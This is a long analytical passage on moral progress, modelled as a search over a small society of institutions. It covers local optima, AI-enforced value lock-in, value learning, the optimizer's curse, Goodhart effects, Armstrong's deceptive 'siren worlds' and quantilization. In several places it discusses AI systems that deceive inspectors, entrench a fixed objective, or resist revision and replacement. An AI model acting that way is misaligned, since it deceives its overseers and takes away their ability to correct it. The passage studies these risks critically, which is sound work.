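More broadly, Barrett proposes that reformers should care about how *progressive* an institutional arrangement is, meaning how likely it is to keep improving and how fast. He thinks solving one injustice at a time is short-sighted, because a solution can block a better one later. But he thinks we can't know the ideal society, or the way there, well enough to make sacrifices for it. Reformers should instead weigh justice now against the capacity for further improvement, whatever that improvement turns out to be.

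Barrett wants institutions to try many promising reforms, learn from the results, and keep only what works. He discusses two models. In experimental democracy, citizens deliberate and vote on which reforms to try and then on which to keep. In a polycentric system, several jurisdictions try different rules at once and watch one another. He thinks the two differ mostly in emphasis.

One obstacle he mentions is that politicians oversell reforms to get them passed and then have a reason to prevent anyone from checking whether the reforms worked. Removing such an obstacle may not make society more just this year, but it would make later mistakes easier to notice.

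An AI that gave even modest weight to further improvement could choose 010 as its first step from 000. The second institution adds less than the first, but 010 has two better neighbours and 100 has none. The maximum-expansion rule, which counts improving neighbours, is a crude version of this idea.

One objection is that if we can't identify the ideally just society, we can't identify the ideally progressive one either. Barrett replies that we don't need to, because we can find and fix particular things that stop us learning. This seems right, but it is still hill-climbing, only toward a greater capacity for improvement instead of greater justice, and it could also stop at a lesser peak. Barrett admits that there is no guarantee against this, but argues that the risk is smaller because learning more usually makes later improvements easier.

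It is less clear how this helps a society already at 100. Barrett's view allows a reform that lowers justice for a while if people learn enough from it, so a government could keep 110 running to find out what the third institution adds. But the view doesn't provide a way to choose which of many disappointing trials to continue, and that choice requires a prediction.

### How much can an AI find out by simulation?

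An AI with a good model of society could run all five methods inside that model. It could restart a million times, anneal at high temperature and try bizarre constitutions for the sake of novelty, and people would have to live through only the route it finally recommended.

This would spare the society the search but not the transition. If the simulation finds 111, the society still has to change two institutions at once or spend some time at 58. The simulation can help by finding the shortest dip, predicting who will lose, and estimating how much compensation they will need.

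Predictions about a society become less reliable the more it differs from ours, which Barrett, following Gaus, calls error inflation. We can check and correct a model against the society we have, but not against one that doesn't exist, and a mistake about one institution carries over into predictions about the others. So we should trust a prediction about changing the minimum wage more than one about changing the minimum wage and corporate tax together, and we should trust a prediction about a redesigned economy much less than either.

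The problem of noisy scores also gets worse here, because the AI is comparing far more options than a society's immediate neighbours. Suppose the typical error is 2 points for a single reform and grows by half with each further reform. The last column gives the gain that the best-looking package would appear to offer in a society with thirty yes/no institutions if none of the packages were really an improvement. (It assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If similar packages shared errors, the figures would be lower.)

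| Reforms in the package | Number of possible packages | Typical error | Apparent gain from the best-looking package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 435 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 142,506 | 10 | 45 |

These errors are far too small to explain a predicted gain of 40 from two reforms, like the one from 100 to 111, but they could account for all of a predicted gain of 45 from five reforms. Simulation is therefore most useful for leaving a lesser peak when a better slope is nearby. An AI that proposed many reforms to reach a distant peak would need much stronger evidence.

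The table also covers only random errors. If the model wrongly assumes that people will obey a new law, every simulation will repeat the mistake, and running a million more will only make the AI more confident. The model may also omit factors that nobody has thought of. Barrett doubts that anyone could have predicted what the printing press or the internet would do to institutions, and an AI's model of society would have to allow for inventions that don't exist yet.

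Trials can expose some of these mistakes, so the AI would do better to use its simulations to choose experiments than to replace them. It could look for pairs of reforms that seem harmful separately but promising together, and offer one to a district whose residents knew the odds, were guaranteed compensation and could reverse the reforms. The AI would then use the result to correct its model before recommending anything for the whole country. The residents would still discover any mistake by living through it, and some of their losses might be beyond compensation.

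## When does a lesser peak become permanent?

A society stuck at state 100 can still leave. No single reform raises its score of 60, but its people could accept a slightly worse year at 110 and go on to 111, or a recession could push them off the peak. Under *lock-in*, neither can happen, and the society stays at 100 even if everyone in it discovers that 111 is better.

A society is completely locked in at x if its neighbourhood N(x) contains only x. Unlike being stuck, lock-in doesn't depend on the scores, only on which steps are possible. Any locked-in state is therefore a local optimum, however bad it is, because its neighbourhood contains no better state.

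In practice, lock-in is a matter of probability. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of definitions, quotes Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), who call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Suppose a society at 100 has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year. It would stay 50 years on average, with about a 1 in 24,000 chance of still being there after 500 years. If an AI cut the yearly chance of leaving to one in a million, the society would almost certainly still be there after 500 years.

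A hill-climbing AI could make a lesser peak permanent just by following its objective. Once it has stopped at a peak worth 100 points, it scores every move away as a loss. If it also commands the police, it counts stopping people from trying to reach a peak worth 110 as preventing a loss of 2 points.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes a milder danger in research, where AI that speeds up work within the present framework also makes that framework harder to abandon. In the eight-state society, suppose an AI runs the first institution so well that the score of state 100 rises from 60 to 75 and the other scores stay the same. The dip on the way to 111 grows from 2 points to 17, and the eventual gain shrinks from 40 to 25. People are better off and can still leave, but they have less reason to do so.

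### Enforcing a fixed objective

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could keep a set of values in force indefinitely. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a single power that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It could proceed like this:

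1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Let the AGI govern, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in unclear cases, and stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, reload the original to check that they still have the same goal.

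The fourth step has no precedent. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later officials interpret the founding documents differently. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

If the constitution is a moral objective, this plan fixes the function but not necessarily the society, because the AI could still carry out reforms as conditions changed or its estimates improved. Kanwal and colleagues similarly define moral progress as better performance relative to a fixed objective. But if the function undervalues 111, better estimates will only make the AI more confident in its mistake, and comparing the function with the stored original will not reveal the error.

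Such mistakes are likely, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will come to care about. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the example of an objective written in 2026 that leaves out the welfare of digital minds. By 2050 people might recognise the omission but find the systems too entrenched to change. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further, arguing that any fixed morality freezes the outlook of one time and place, since different moral systems suit different conditions. Someone who believes in a single correct morality also has just as much reason not to make an early estimate of it permanent.

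The plan also depends on the AI doing what its designers intended, so *Here Are The Pathways* lists successful alignment to bad values among the ways AI could help create a totalitarian regime. Research that makes an AI's goals more reliable removes one source of disaster, but it also provides a tool this kind of lock-in needs.

An AI that people are free to give up is much less likely to last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who can adopt an AI that limits them to moral actions. Adopting the AI makes their cooperation credible, which leads others to cooperate too, but this benefits selfish people more than it benefits those who cooperate only when others do. The selfish share of the population grows, and adoption eventually falls to zero. Letting people refuse to deal with one another can prevent this, though some outcomes in the model still favour the selfish.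 A good moral AI may therefore disappear unless its use is enforced, but enforcement also makes a bad one hard to remove.

### Old versions and lost skills

A society can become very hard to change even without a single ruler. Waldner points out that later developers may copy or adapt an early model's moral representation and keep it in use long after better ones exist. The population of systems may then be hard to update even if each system is easy to update on its own.

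Suppose a government revises its moral objective and the new version favours moving from 100 to 110. The move needs approval from AI systems in five agencies, each of which has an independent 80 per cent chance of using the new version. The chance that all five approve is about 33 per cent, and with 20 agencies it falls to about 1 per cent. Waldner does not estimate how often old versions remain in use. Organisations do eventually replace old software, so this mechanism by itself delays change more than it prevents it, unless the old systems can also block their own replacement.

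People may also lose the ability to manage without the AI. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI lock-in" for this kind of dependence, in which heavy reliance on AI erodes human skills. This is a different but related meaning of the term. If nobody remembers how to run a court or a tax office without the AI, a society that could legally dismiss it may have no workable alternative.

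### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Lock-in can also happen without enforcement, if people stop forming the opinions that would lead them elsewhere. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn from the people they have influenced.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The people tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these and reports back. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's by λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again when the AI returns it to them.

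With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit of the AI's confidence reaches each person as 0.11 units. The AI then counts each of those at 0.11, so 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 units come back to it. The recycled confidence grows on every trip. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units come back, and it fades away. In general, the group locks in a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Below this threshold, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows linearly, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and the earliest ones largely determine the estimates.

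The theorem shows that the group has zero probability of settling on exactly the right number, but not that it will be far wrong. A group with good early evidence could lock in something very close to the truth. The model also assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues note that a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. They also note that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of people counteract lock-in.

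They also ran a simulation with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. Each agent had an opinion, scored from 0 to 1, on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose opinions came from the group. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

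The instructions may have caused part of this. They described the authority as an expert and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance, which discourages moderate answers. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation doesn't show whether evidence would have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues took their real data from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and picked out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They measured diversity mainly by the typical distance in the tree between two concepts from users' messages.

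By that measure, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. At all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, the trend bent downward. In a further analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, which controlled for language, time and several other differences, an update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant:

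| Measure | Change per version update | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of topics (entropy) | −0.106 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations (Jaccard distance) | −0.101 | 0.030 |
| Main measure | negative, in different units | 0.070 |

Each of the two significant changes is about a seventh of the unexplained within-user standard deviation. Both effects are small, although small effects could add up over many updates.

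Qiu and colleagues also say that they don't know why diversity dropped, and that other events at the same dates could be responsible. They didn't establish that the new versions had learned from WildChat users, only that such users probably resemble ChatGPT users in general. A new version could also narrow people's questions because it is better at certain tasks, without having learned anything from earlier users. The data are consistent with a feedback loop but don't show that one exists, and a loss of variety over a year is far from permanent agreement.

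Variety matters because a society needs people somewhere who are trying something else. If three regions start from independent random states, the chance that at least one reaches 111 is over 98 per cent. If they all adopt the same randomly drawn starting institutions from one AI adviser, the chance falls to 75 per cent, the same as for a single region. If the adviser starts them all at 000, every region ends at 100 and none can learn from the others.

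### Could this century settle the distant future?

Many people who care about the distant future doubt that anything we do now will affect it for long, apart from preventing human extinction. They expect other effects to *wash out* as later events overwhelm them. MacAskill replies that the same people usually think an AI takeover would also be bad in the long run, even though an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this must believe that an event this century can make a distant civilisation predictably better or worse. It is then hard to rule out that other developments, such as which country comes to dominate the world, could do the same.

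History seems to support the sceptics, since even very powerful regimes have fallen. MacAskill answers with the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. He argues that technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies moving:

| What has unsettled past regimes | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | digital minds, or an end to ageing |
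| The next generation has different values | choosing the preferences of new people and AI systems |
| People change their minds | altering one's own mind to make a belief permanent |
| Unexpected inventions and disasters | better forecasts, and eventually little left to invent |
| Foreign rivals | one dominant power, or weapons that greatly favour defence |

If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, for example, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been Stalin. A dictator who could design his citizens wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would sincerely support him. Free societies face a milder version of the same risk. If moral progress depends on young people growing up with somewhat different views from their parents, a generation that chose its children's values could end that progress even if it meant well.

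MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come well before all this technology exists. A government that can secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power shrinks. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in each period, the government has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, but it is certain to lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

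MacAskill estimates overall that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and each now seems equally likely. Cutting the variance by a third is then like becoming about 79 per cent sure which it will be. That would settle a great deal in one century but still leave much open. MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and doesn't derive it.

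The mechanisms in the table are partly alternatives, so his case doesn't need all of them. But most of them assume that AGI arrives and greatly speeds up other technology, so they could all fail together. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he chose lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no detailed technical report supported it. He had relied on informal notes by Riedel, who later helped to write *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* fills some of that gap. It argues that lasting institutions are possible, which is easier to defend than the claim that someone will build them.

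An event can also matter for a long time without our knowing how to influence it for the better. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments surprisingly robust, but suggests that many of the actions he recommends would have no effect. MacAskill's definition of lock-in is also broad. It counts any event that greatly narrows the range of likely futures, even if society keeps changing within that range. A society locked in by this definition could still get from 100 to 111.

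These objections weaken the estimate more than they weaken the warning. Past regimes fell for identifiable reasons, but if AI might remove those reasons, it would be unwise to rely on them to bring down future regimes.

### Gains worth locking in

Some arrangements ought to be hard to reverse. Few people would want a constitution that let a narrow majority bring back slavery, and an AI that made slavery's return impossible would prevent an enormous harm. MacAskill observes that leaving values open can look reckless if fascists might one day take over, but that fascists could reason the same way about liberal democracy. Many defenders of slavery in 1750 were sure of their values, and an AI that enforced those values would have preserved slavery.

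The more institutions a society fixes permanently, the fewer states remain possible. Thirty yes/no institutions allow about 1.07 billion states. Permanently banning one institution leaves about 537 million, fixing ten leaves about a million, and fixing all thirty leaves one. A permanent ban on slavery is therefore a very limited form of lock-in, and it loses little of value if we have no reason to want any society with slavery. A permanent ban on the second institution in the eight-state society would also fix only one institution, but it would make 111 permanently unreachable.

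So the best candidates for permanence are rules that prohibit clear wrongs without blocking the way to anything better. Even these carry some risk. MacAskill warns that a commitment to a few minimal norms could gradually grow into something more thorough.

### Could an AI correct its own objective?

An AI might be able to escape a mistaken objective through *value learning*, which means treating the objective as an estimate of what people want and continuing to improve that estimate. In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Dearnaley argues that a capable AI whose goals start close enough to ours will on its own see the need for value learning and will converge on what we want. The basin in the title is a set of possible objectives for the AI, not a set of states of society.

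An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an AI with a better objective is also better at correcting it, so that an error of e becomes e²/10 after each revision. An error of 8 shrinks to 6.4, then 4.1, then 1.7. An error of 12 grows to 14.4, then 20.7. The same process improves an AI that starts with an error below 10 and worsens one that starts above it, so the edge of the basin is at 10.

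Dearnaley sets three conditions. The AI must be willing to change its objective, which he calls U, and must remain willing after many revisions. This is difficult because an AI that maximises U will expect to achieve less U if it starts maximising something else. It therefore needs some other standard for deciding whether to replace U, such as what its designers would approve of if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

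The AI must also care about that standard. Dearnaley thinks a capable AI would find it fairly obvious that we want it to share our values, but an AI that understood this and didn't care would be outside the basin. Finally, the revisions must make progress overall without taking the AI out of the basin along the way. Dearnaley compares this to a large scientific research project, so the AI and the people working with it need considerable ability as well as good intentions.

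He tries to support the argument with an account of purpose. He says that living things get their purposes from evolution and objects get theirs from whoever made them. An AI should therefore conclude, on his account, that its purpose is whatever its makers intended, or should have intended. He recognises that an AI trained on human writing may miss this point because it may think of itself as a person with its own interests.

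But an AI could follow the argument perfectly, accept that its makers intended one thing, and still want another, just as people use contraception despite what evolution "designed" them for. The argument depends mostly on the requirement that the AI already cares about our wishes. Dearnaley also ties the AI's makers' purposes to their genetic fitness, which is a poor guide to what people have reason to want.

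The process could also stall if human values don't determine a single direction of improvement. Dearnaley allows that this might happen at some point, and that the AI could then continue only if it resolved the ambiguity.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, raising λ₁, the strength with which the AI learns from people, moves the group closer to the threshold for lock-in. An AI that had changed people's preferences could then learn those preferences, find that everyone agreed with it, and conclude that its objective was correct. To avoid this, it would have to estimate which opinions people had formed independently of it and give the others less weight, which would be hard once nearly everyone used it.

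### What it costs to keep a way out

An AI that judges changes by its objective will always favour keeping that objective, so the power to revise it must lie with people or institutions that the AI cannot overrule. They must also be able to retire old copies of the AI, or the revision would reach only some of the systems in use. However, anyone who captures this power can make the objective worse. Requiring a large majority for revisions makes capture harder, but it also lets a minority block the correction of a serious mistake. It may make sense to make a ban on slavery much harder to revise than a tax system, though someone would have to decide which rules deserve the extra protection.

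Reversible steps allow a society to fix mistakes that nobody foresaw. Suppose an irreversible reform would raise the score by 5 points but rule out a later gain of 40, while a reversible version would raise it by only 3. The reversible version is then better if the chance of finding the later gain is above 5 per cent, ignoring any delay in finding it. In the meantime, society gives up 2 points and may also have to keep old skills and institutions ready for use.

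Some steps would be extremely hard to reverse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of a country or company that claims the solar system's resources first. It could gain about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow every rival without a war. Waiting for an international agreement would keep other outcomes possible, but it would delay any benefits and might give the advantage to whoever refused to wait.

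Preserving diversity means letting some regions keep arrangements that the AI considers inferior. If two of three equally large regions score 100 and the third stays at 60, the average is about 87 instead of 100, and the people in the third region bear the whole loss. Accepting this loss may be worthwhile if the present scores could be wrong, since the third region might have something the others lack. The loss is easier to justify if the region's residents can move away, and much harder if the low score comes from oppressing people who can't leave.

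## Is the global optimum always the better place to end?

The global optimum is the better place to end only if the objective scores it correctly. In the eight-state table, state 111 has the highest score, so stopping at state 100 has looked like a failure. But suppose the scores are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the moral value people have in mind, and they are correct for every state except 111, whose true value is 20.

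An AI that starts at 000 and follows steepest ascent stops at 100, a local optimum with a true value of 60. One that starts at 010 goes to 011 and then to 111, the global optimum, and the true value rises from 55 to 70 and then falls to 20. The first AI therefore ends 40 points higher in true value than the second. Averaged over all eight starting states, steepest ascent reaches a score of 90 and a true value of 30. If an AI at 100 looked two reforms ahead, it would take the society's true value from 60 to 58 and then to 20.

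If the designers think state 111 has a value of either 100 or 20, moving there from state 100 is a good bet only if the higher value is more likely than not. The search itself makes a mistake more likely to affect the top state than any other.

### Why errors collect at the top

Measurement errors make the best-looking of many neighbouring states seem better than it is. Mistakes in the objective function have the same effect, even if it overrates and underrates states equally often. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for decisions in general.

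*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof about the error in the highest score, where an option's error is its score minus its true value. Let A be the option with the highest score and B the option that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error is at least as large as B's. If B's error averages zero, A's must average zero or more.

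The overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose true values and errors are independent, each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average society is worth 50. The best-looking of 10 societies will score about 72 and be worth about 61. The best-looking of 1,000 will score about 96 and be worth about 73, so the overestimate rises from about 11 points to about 23.

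But it also finds a better society. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. An AI could correct the estimate by moving each score towards what it would have expected before seeing the score, a Bayesian method that *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends. In this example, this correction would halve each score's distance from 50.

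That correction can reverse the ranking if some scores are more reliable than others, but leaves it unchanged if all are equally reliable. Suppose a nearby society scores 60, and its score is reliable enough for the AI to keep 90 per cent of the distance from 50. A very different society scores 80, but its score is less reliable, so the AI keeps only 25 per cent of the distance. The corrected scores are 59 and 57.5, so the nearby society ranks higher.

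Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a correction would come from. This is a serious difficulty here, because nobody has a record of how well moral objectives predict the value of societies that have never existed. His alternative is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that would still meet it under the largest error:

robustness = (score − minimum) / typical error

Suppose the typical error is 2 points for state 100 and 20 points for state 111. If the minimum acceptable value is 50, state 100 has a robustness of 5 and state 111 has 2.5. If the minimum is 58, their robustness falls to 1 and 2.1, so state 111 becomes the better choice. A cautious chooser therefore prefers the lower peak only if it is comfortably above the minimum.

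*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting states for ever higher scores can end up doing no better, on average, than picking at random. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.) The theorem assumes that the error in a state's score is independent of the state's true value and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. It also assumes that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. If we then accept only states that score at least t, and keep raising t, the expected true value of an accepted state approaches the average for all states, because an enormous score is nearly always due to an enormous error.

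### Societies that only look good

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues against searching all possible futures for the one that looks best. He imagines a malicious AI that people have restricted to designing future worlds for them to inspect. If they approve of a world, the AI's plan will bring it about. A world is too complicated to inspect fully, so the AI can design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which passes every test but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look.

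An honest search through all possible worlds would also find any siren world that a malicious AI could design, because that world is already among them. Armstrong also describes *marketing worlds*, which hide no deliberate evil but are optimized entirely for scoring well. If the inspectors look for signs of happiness, for example, people in the winning world will display them constantly, while people in a happy society would show them less often because they are busy with other things. Adding more checks changes which world wins, but the search still picks the world that best passes them.

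A search for the highest score doesn't choose worlds in proportion to their numbers, so it can pick a fake even if good worlds are more common. Good worlds should outnumber fakes if it is easier to make people happy than to fake their happiness, which it may be. Suppose a function scores most worlds correctly, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, but one world in 10,000 is a fake that scores 200 and is worth nothing. The table shows what happens when an AI picks the highest-scoring world from a random sample.

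| States searched | Chance of finding a fake | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

Searching about 100 states is best here. A smaller search misses good societies, and a much larger one nearly always finds a fake.

Armstrong suggests taking the first acceptable world, picking at random among acceptable ones, or searching only realistic futures, such as the roughly 33.5 million that 25 yes/no decisions could produce. He adds the condition that none of the decisions may switch on an AI that itself tries to maximise the score. But a search of 33.5 million futures is small enough to avoid fakes only if they are extremely rare. If one future in 10,000 were a fake, the search would include more than 3,000 of them.

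A hill-climber checks far fewer states than a global search. With thirty yes/no institutions, a climb of 20 steps scores at most about 600 states, so it has roughly a 6 per cent chance of finding a fake if fakes are scattered at random. Getting stuck at a local optimum can therefore accidentally protect a society from a flawed objective.

*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, an online essay, argues that nearly any function short enough to be practical has a global maximum with no place for human civilisation. For example, if a function measures the probability that a certain glass is full of water, pouring water into the glass scores well, but taking over the galaxy and building an enormous structure to protect the glass scores better. A longer function is harder to check, and a single mistake is enough to give it a bad maximum. A function that a machine learns from examples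 may fail in situations unlike those examples, which is where the maximum is likely to be.

The essay gives examples rather than a proof, and "most functions" is weak evidence about the functions people would choose. A random ranking of a billion societies would have a one-in-a-billion chance of putting the best one first, but designers don't pick rankings at random. The author accepts in the comments that an AI may not be able to reach the global maximum. The danger then comes from any bad outcome that scores highly and that the AI can reach, even if it is far from the maximum.

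### Searching less on purpose

A *satisficer* accepts any option that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best. This reduces the pressure to find fakes, but lowering the threshold doesn't make a society any better in the respects the function ignores. The satisficer may also still choose a dangerous option, because a fake can clear the threshold too. It might build a maximiser, since that would be a very effective way to reach the threshold.

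Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a more exact limit called *quantilization*. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes an AI that chooses at random from the top few per cent of a distribution of actions. The distribution, γ, might give each action the probability that a person would take it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks these actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a tenth of the probability, and picks among them in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action a person might take.

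Because the quantilizer keeps a share q of the probability, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the function misses. If c(a) is never negative, multiplying by it and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under γ

Suppose people are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 reform packages, whose scores are evenly spread up to 100. The highest-scoring package does 1,000 points of hidden harm, and the others do none.

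| Rule | Average score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| q = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | about 0 |
| Always take the top package | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Choosing at random from the top tenth of packages gives most of the benefit with a small part of the harm. This bound doesn't require knowing which packages are harmful, but it does assume that they are rare among those people would propose. In the eight-state society, one state is a fake. If an AI chose at random among the four states with the highest scores, the true value would average 52, compared with 20 for the maximiser and 53 for a random pick from all eight. Quantilizing therefore prevents most of the damage there, but does no better than picking at random from all the states.

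The distribution also has to reflect what people normally do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers that choose from a uniform distribution over every available option. Under that distribution, an action that no sensible person would take starts out as likely as any other.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly, which is a particular problem for step-by-step reform. With five separate choices at q = 0.1, a given sequence of reforms can become 100,000 times as likely as it was under γ. If the harms from the reforms simply add up, the total is at most ten times what it would have been under γ. But a harm that comes from the combination could become far more than ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to choosing a policy for the full series of decisions,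 so that the AI can limit their total harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when a scoring function can miss benefits as well as harms. Quantilization still has the best guarantee if the missed benefits have a known upper limit. If only the missed harms have a limit, either imitating people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Social reform could plausibly be like this last case, since an ordinary law can have enormous unforeseen benefits or harms.

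Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car between two hills, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play, while other agents learned to maximise a flawed proxy for the designer's real goal. On all three tasks, the maximisers scored well on the proxy but badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal. Compared with plain imitation, only the strictest quantilizer in the hopping task (q = 0.01) did substantially better, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

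### A lesser peak can also be a bad place to end

A local search considers fewer options than a global one, so it has fewer chances to choose one that the function overrates. But it still follows the proxy. Suppose the function is right about 111 but overrates 100, which is really worth 10. An AI at 000, where life is worth 50, introduces the first institution and stops at 100. That single step makes the society 40 points worse, even though the AI never reaches the global optimum.

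In Carey's driving task, for example, the designer wanted the car to reach the finish line quickly but scored the learner on how far to the right the car was. The learner stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a more gradual version, in which a learner improves its behaviour according to a proxy. The true reward commonly rises at first and then falls, as it does on the route from 010 through 011 to 111. The paper derives a rule for stopping in time. The designer sets a maximum angle by which the true objective could differ from the proxy, and the learner stops before performance on any objective within that angle would start to fall.

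This rule is pessimistic, so it can stop while the true reward is still rising. An AI that stopped at 010 to be safe would miss the 15 points available at 011. The rule also requires a trustworthy limit on the error. A local optimum doesn't provide one, because the AI stops there when the proxy stops rising, and the true reward may have started falling long before.

### What a pleasant future could miss

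The arguments so far favour settling for a society that is good enough. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a very good society could achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. Its example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds.

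They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. If a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than a guaranteed future F, then F is worth less than half as much as the best. They call a future *mostly great* if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, and a *eutopia* if it is worth at least 90 per cent as much.

One argument is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Future people might treat digital minds as property, mistake pleasure for the whole of well-being, or let whoever arrives first claim the resources of space. Slave-owning societies often failed to see that slavery was wrong, and a comfortable future society could have an equally serious fault that nobody in it notices.

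Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48. They treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, so the average future is worth only about 7 per cent of the best feasible one. If the factors were averaged instead of multiplied, that figure would be 58 per cent, which counts as mostly great. The result therefore depends heavily on whether one bad factor can cancel several good ones.

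A product of factors doesn't create local optima by itself, because raising any factor raises the total. The danger is that the moral objective leaves a factor out. Suppose an AI raises four factors from 0.5 to 0.9 while a fifth, which its objective ignores, falls from 0.5 to 0.04. Its score rises from 0.06 to 0.66, but the true value falls from 0.031 to 0.026. The model gives equal reason to want the very best future and to distrust any objective that is supposed to identify it.

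Their other argument concerns scale. On a *linear* view, using twice as many resources equally well creates twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Even a civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy could fall far short, because the best use of resources may be many times better than a good one. On a *bounded* view, value approaches a ceiling as resources grow, but the implications depend on what the ceiling applies to.

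| View | Could a pleasant future be close to the best? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | It leaves most resources unused or uses them less well |
| Bounded for the whole universe | No | Humanity's share is so small that the curve is nearly straight |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, with goods and bads counted separately | Only if it contains almost nothing bad | One star system of misery could outweigh much of the good |
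| Bounded for humanity's contribution, with bads subtracted first | Yes | A large surplus of good makes up for some bad |

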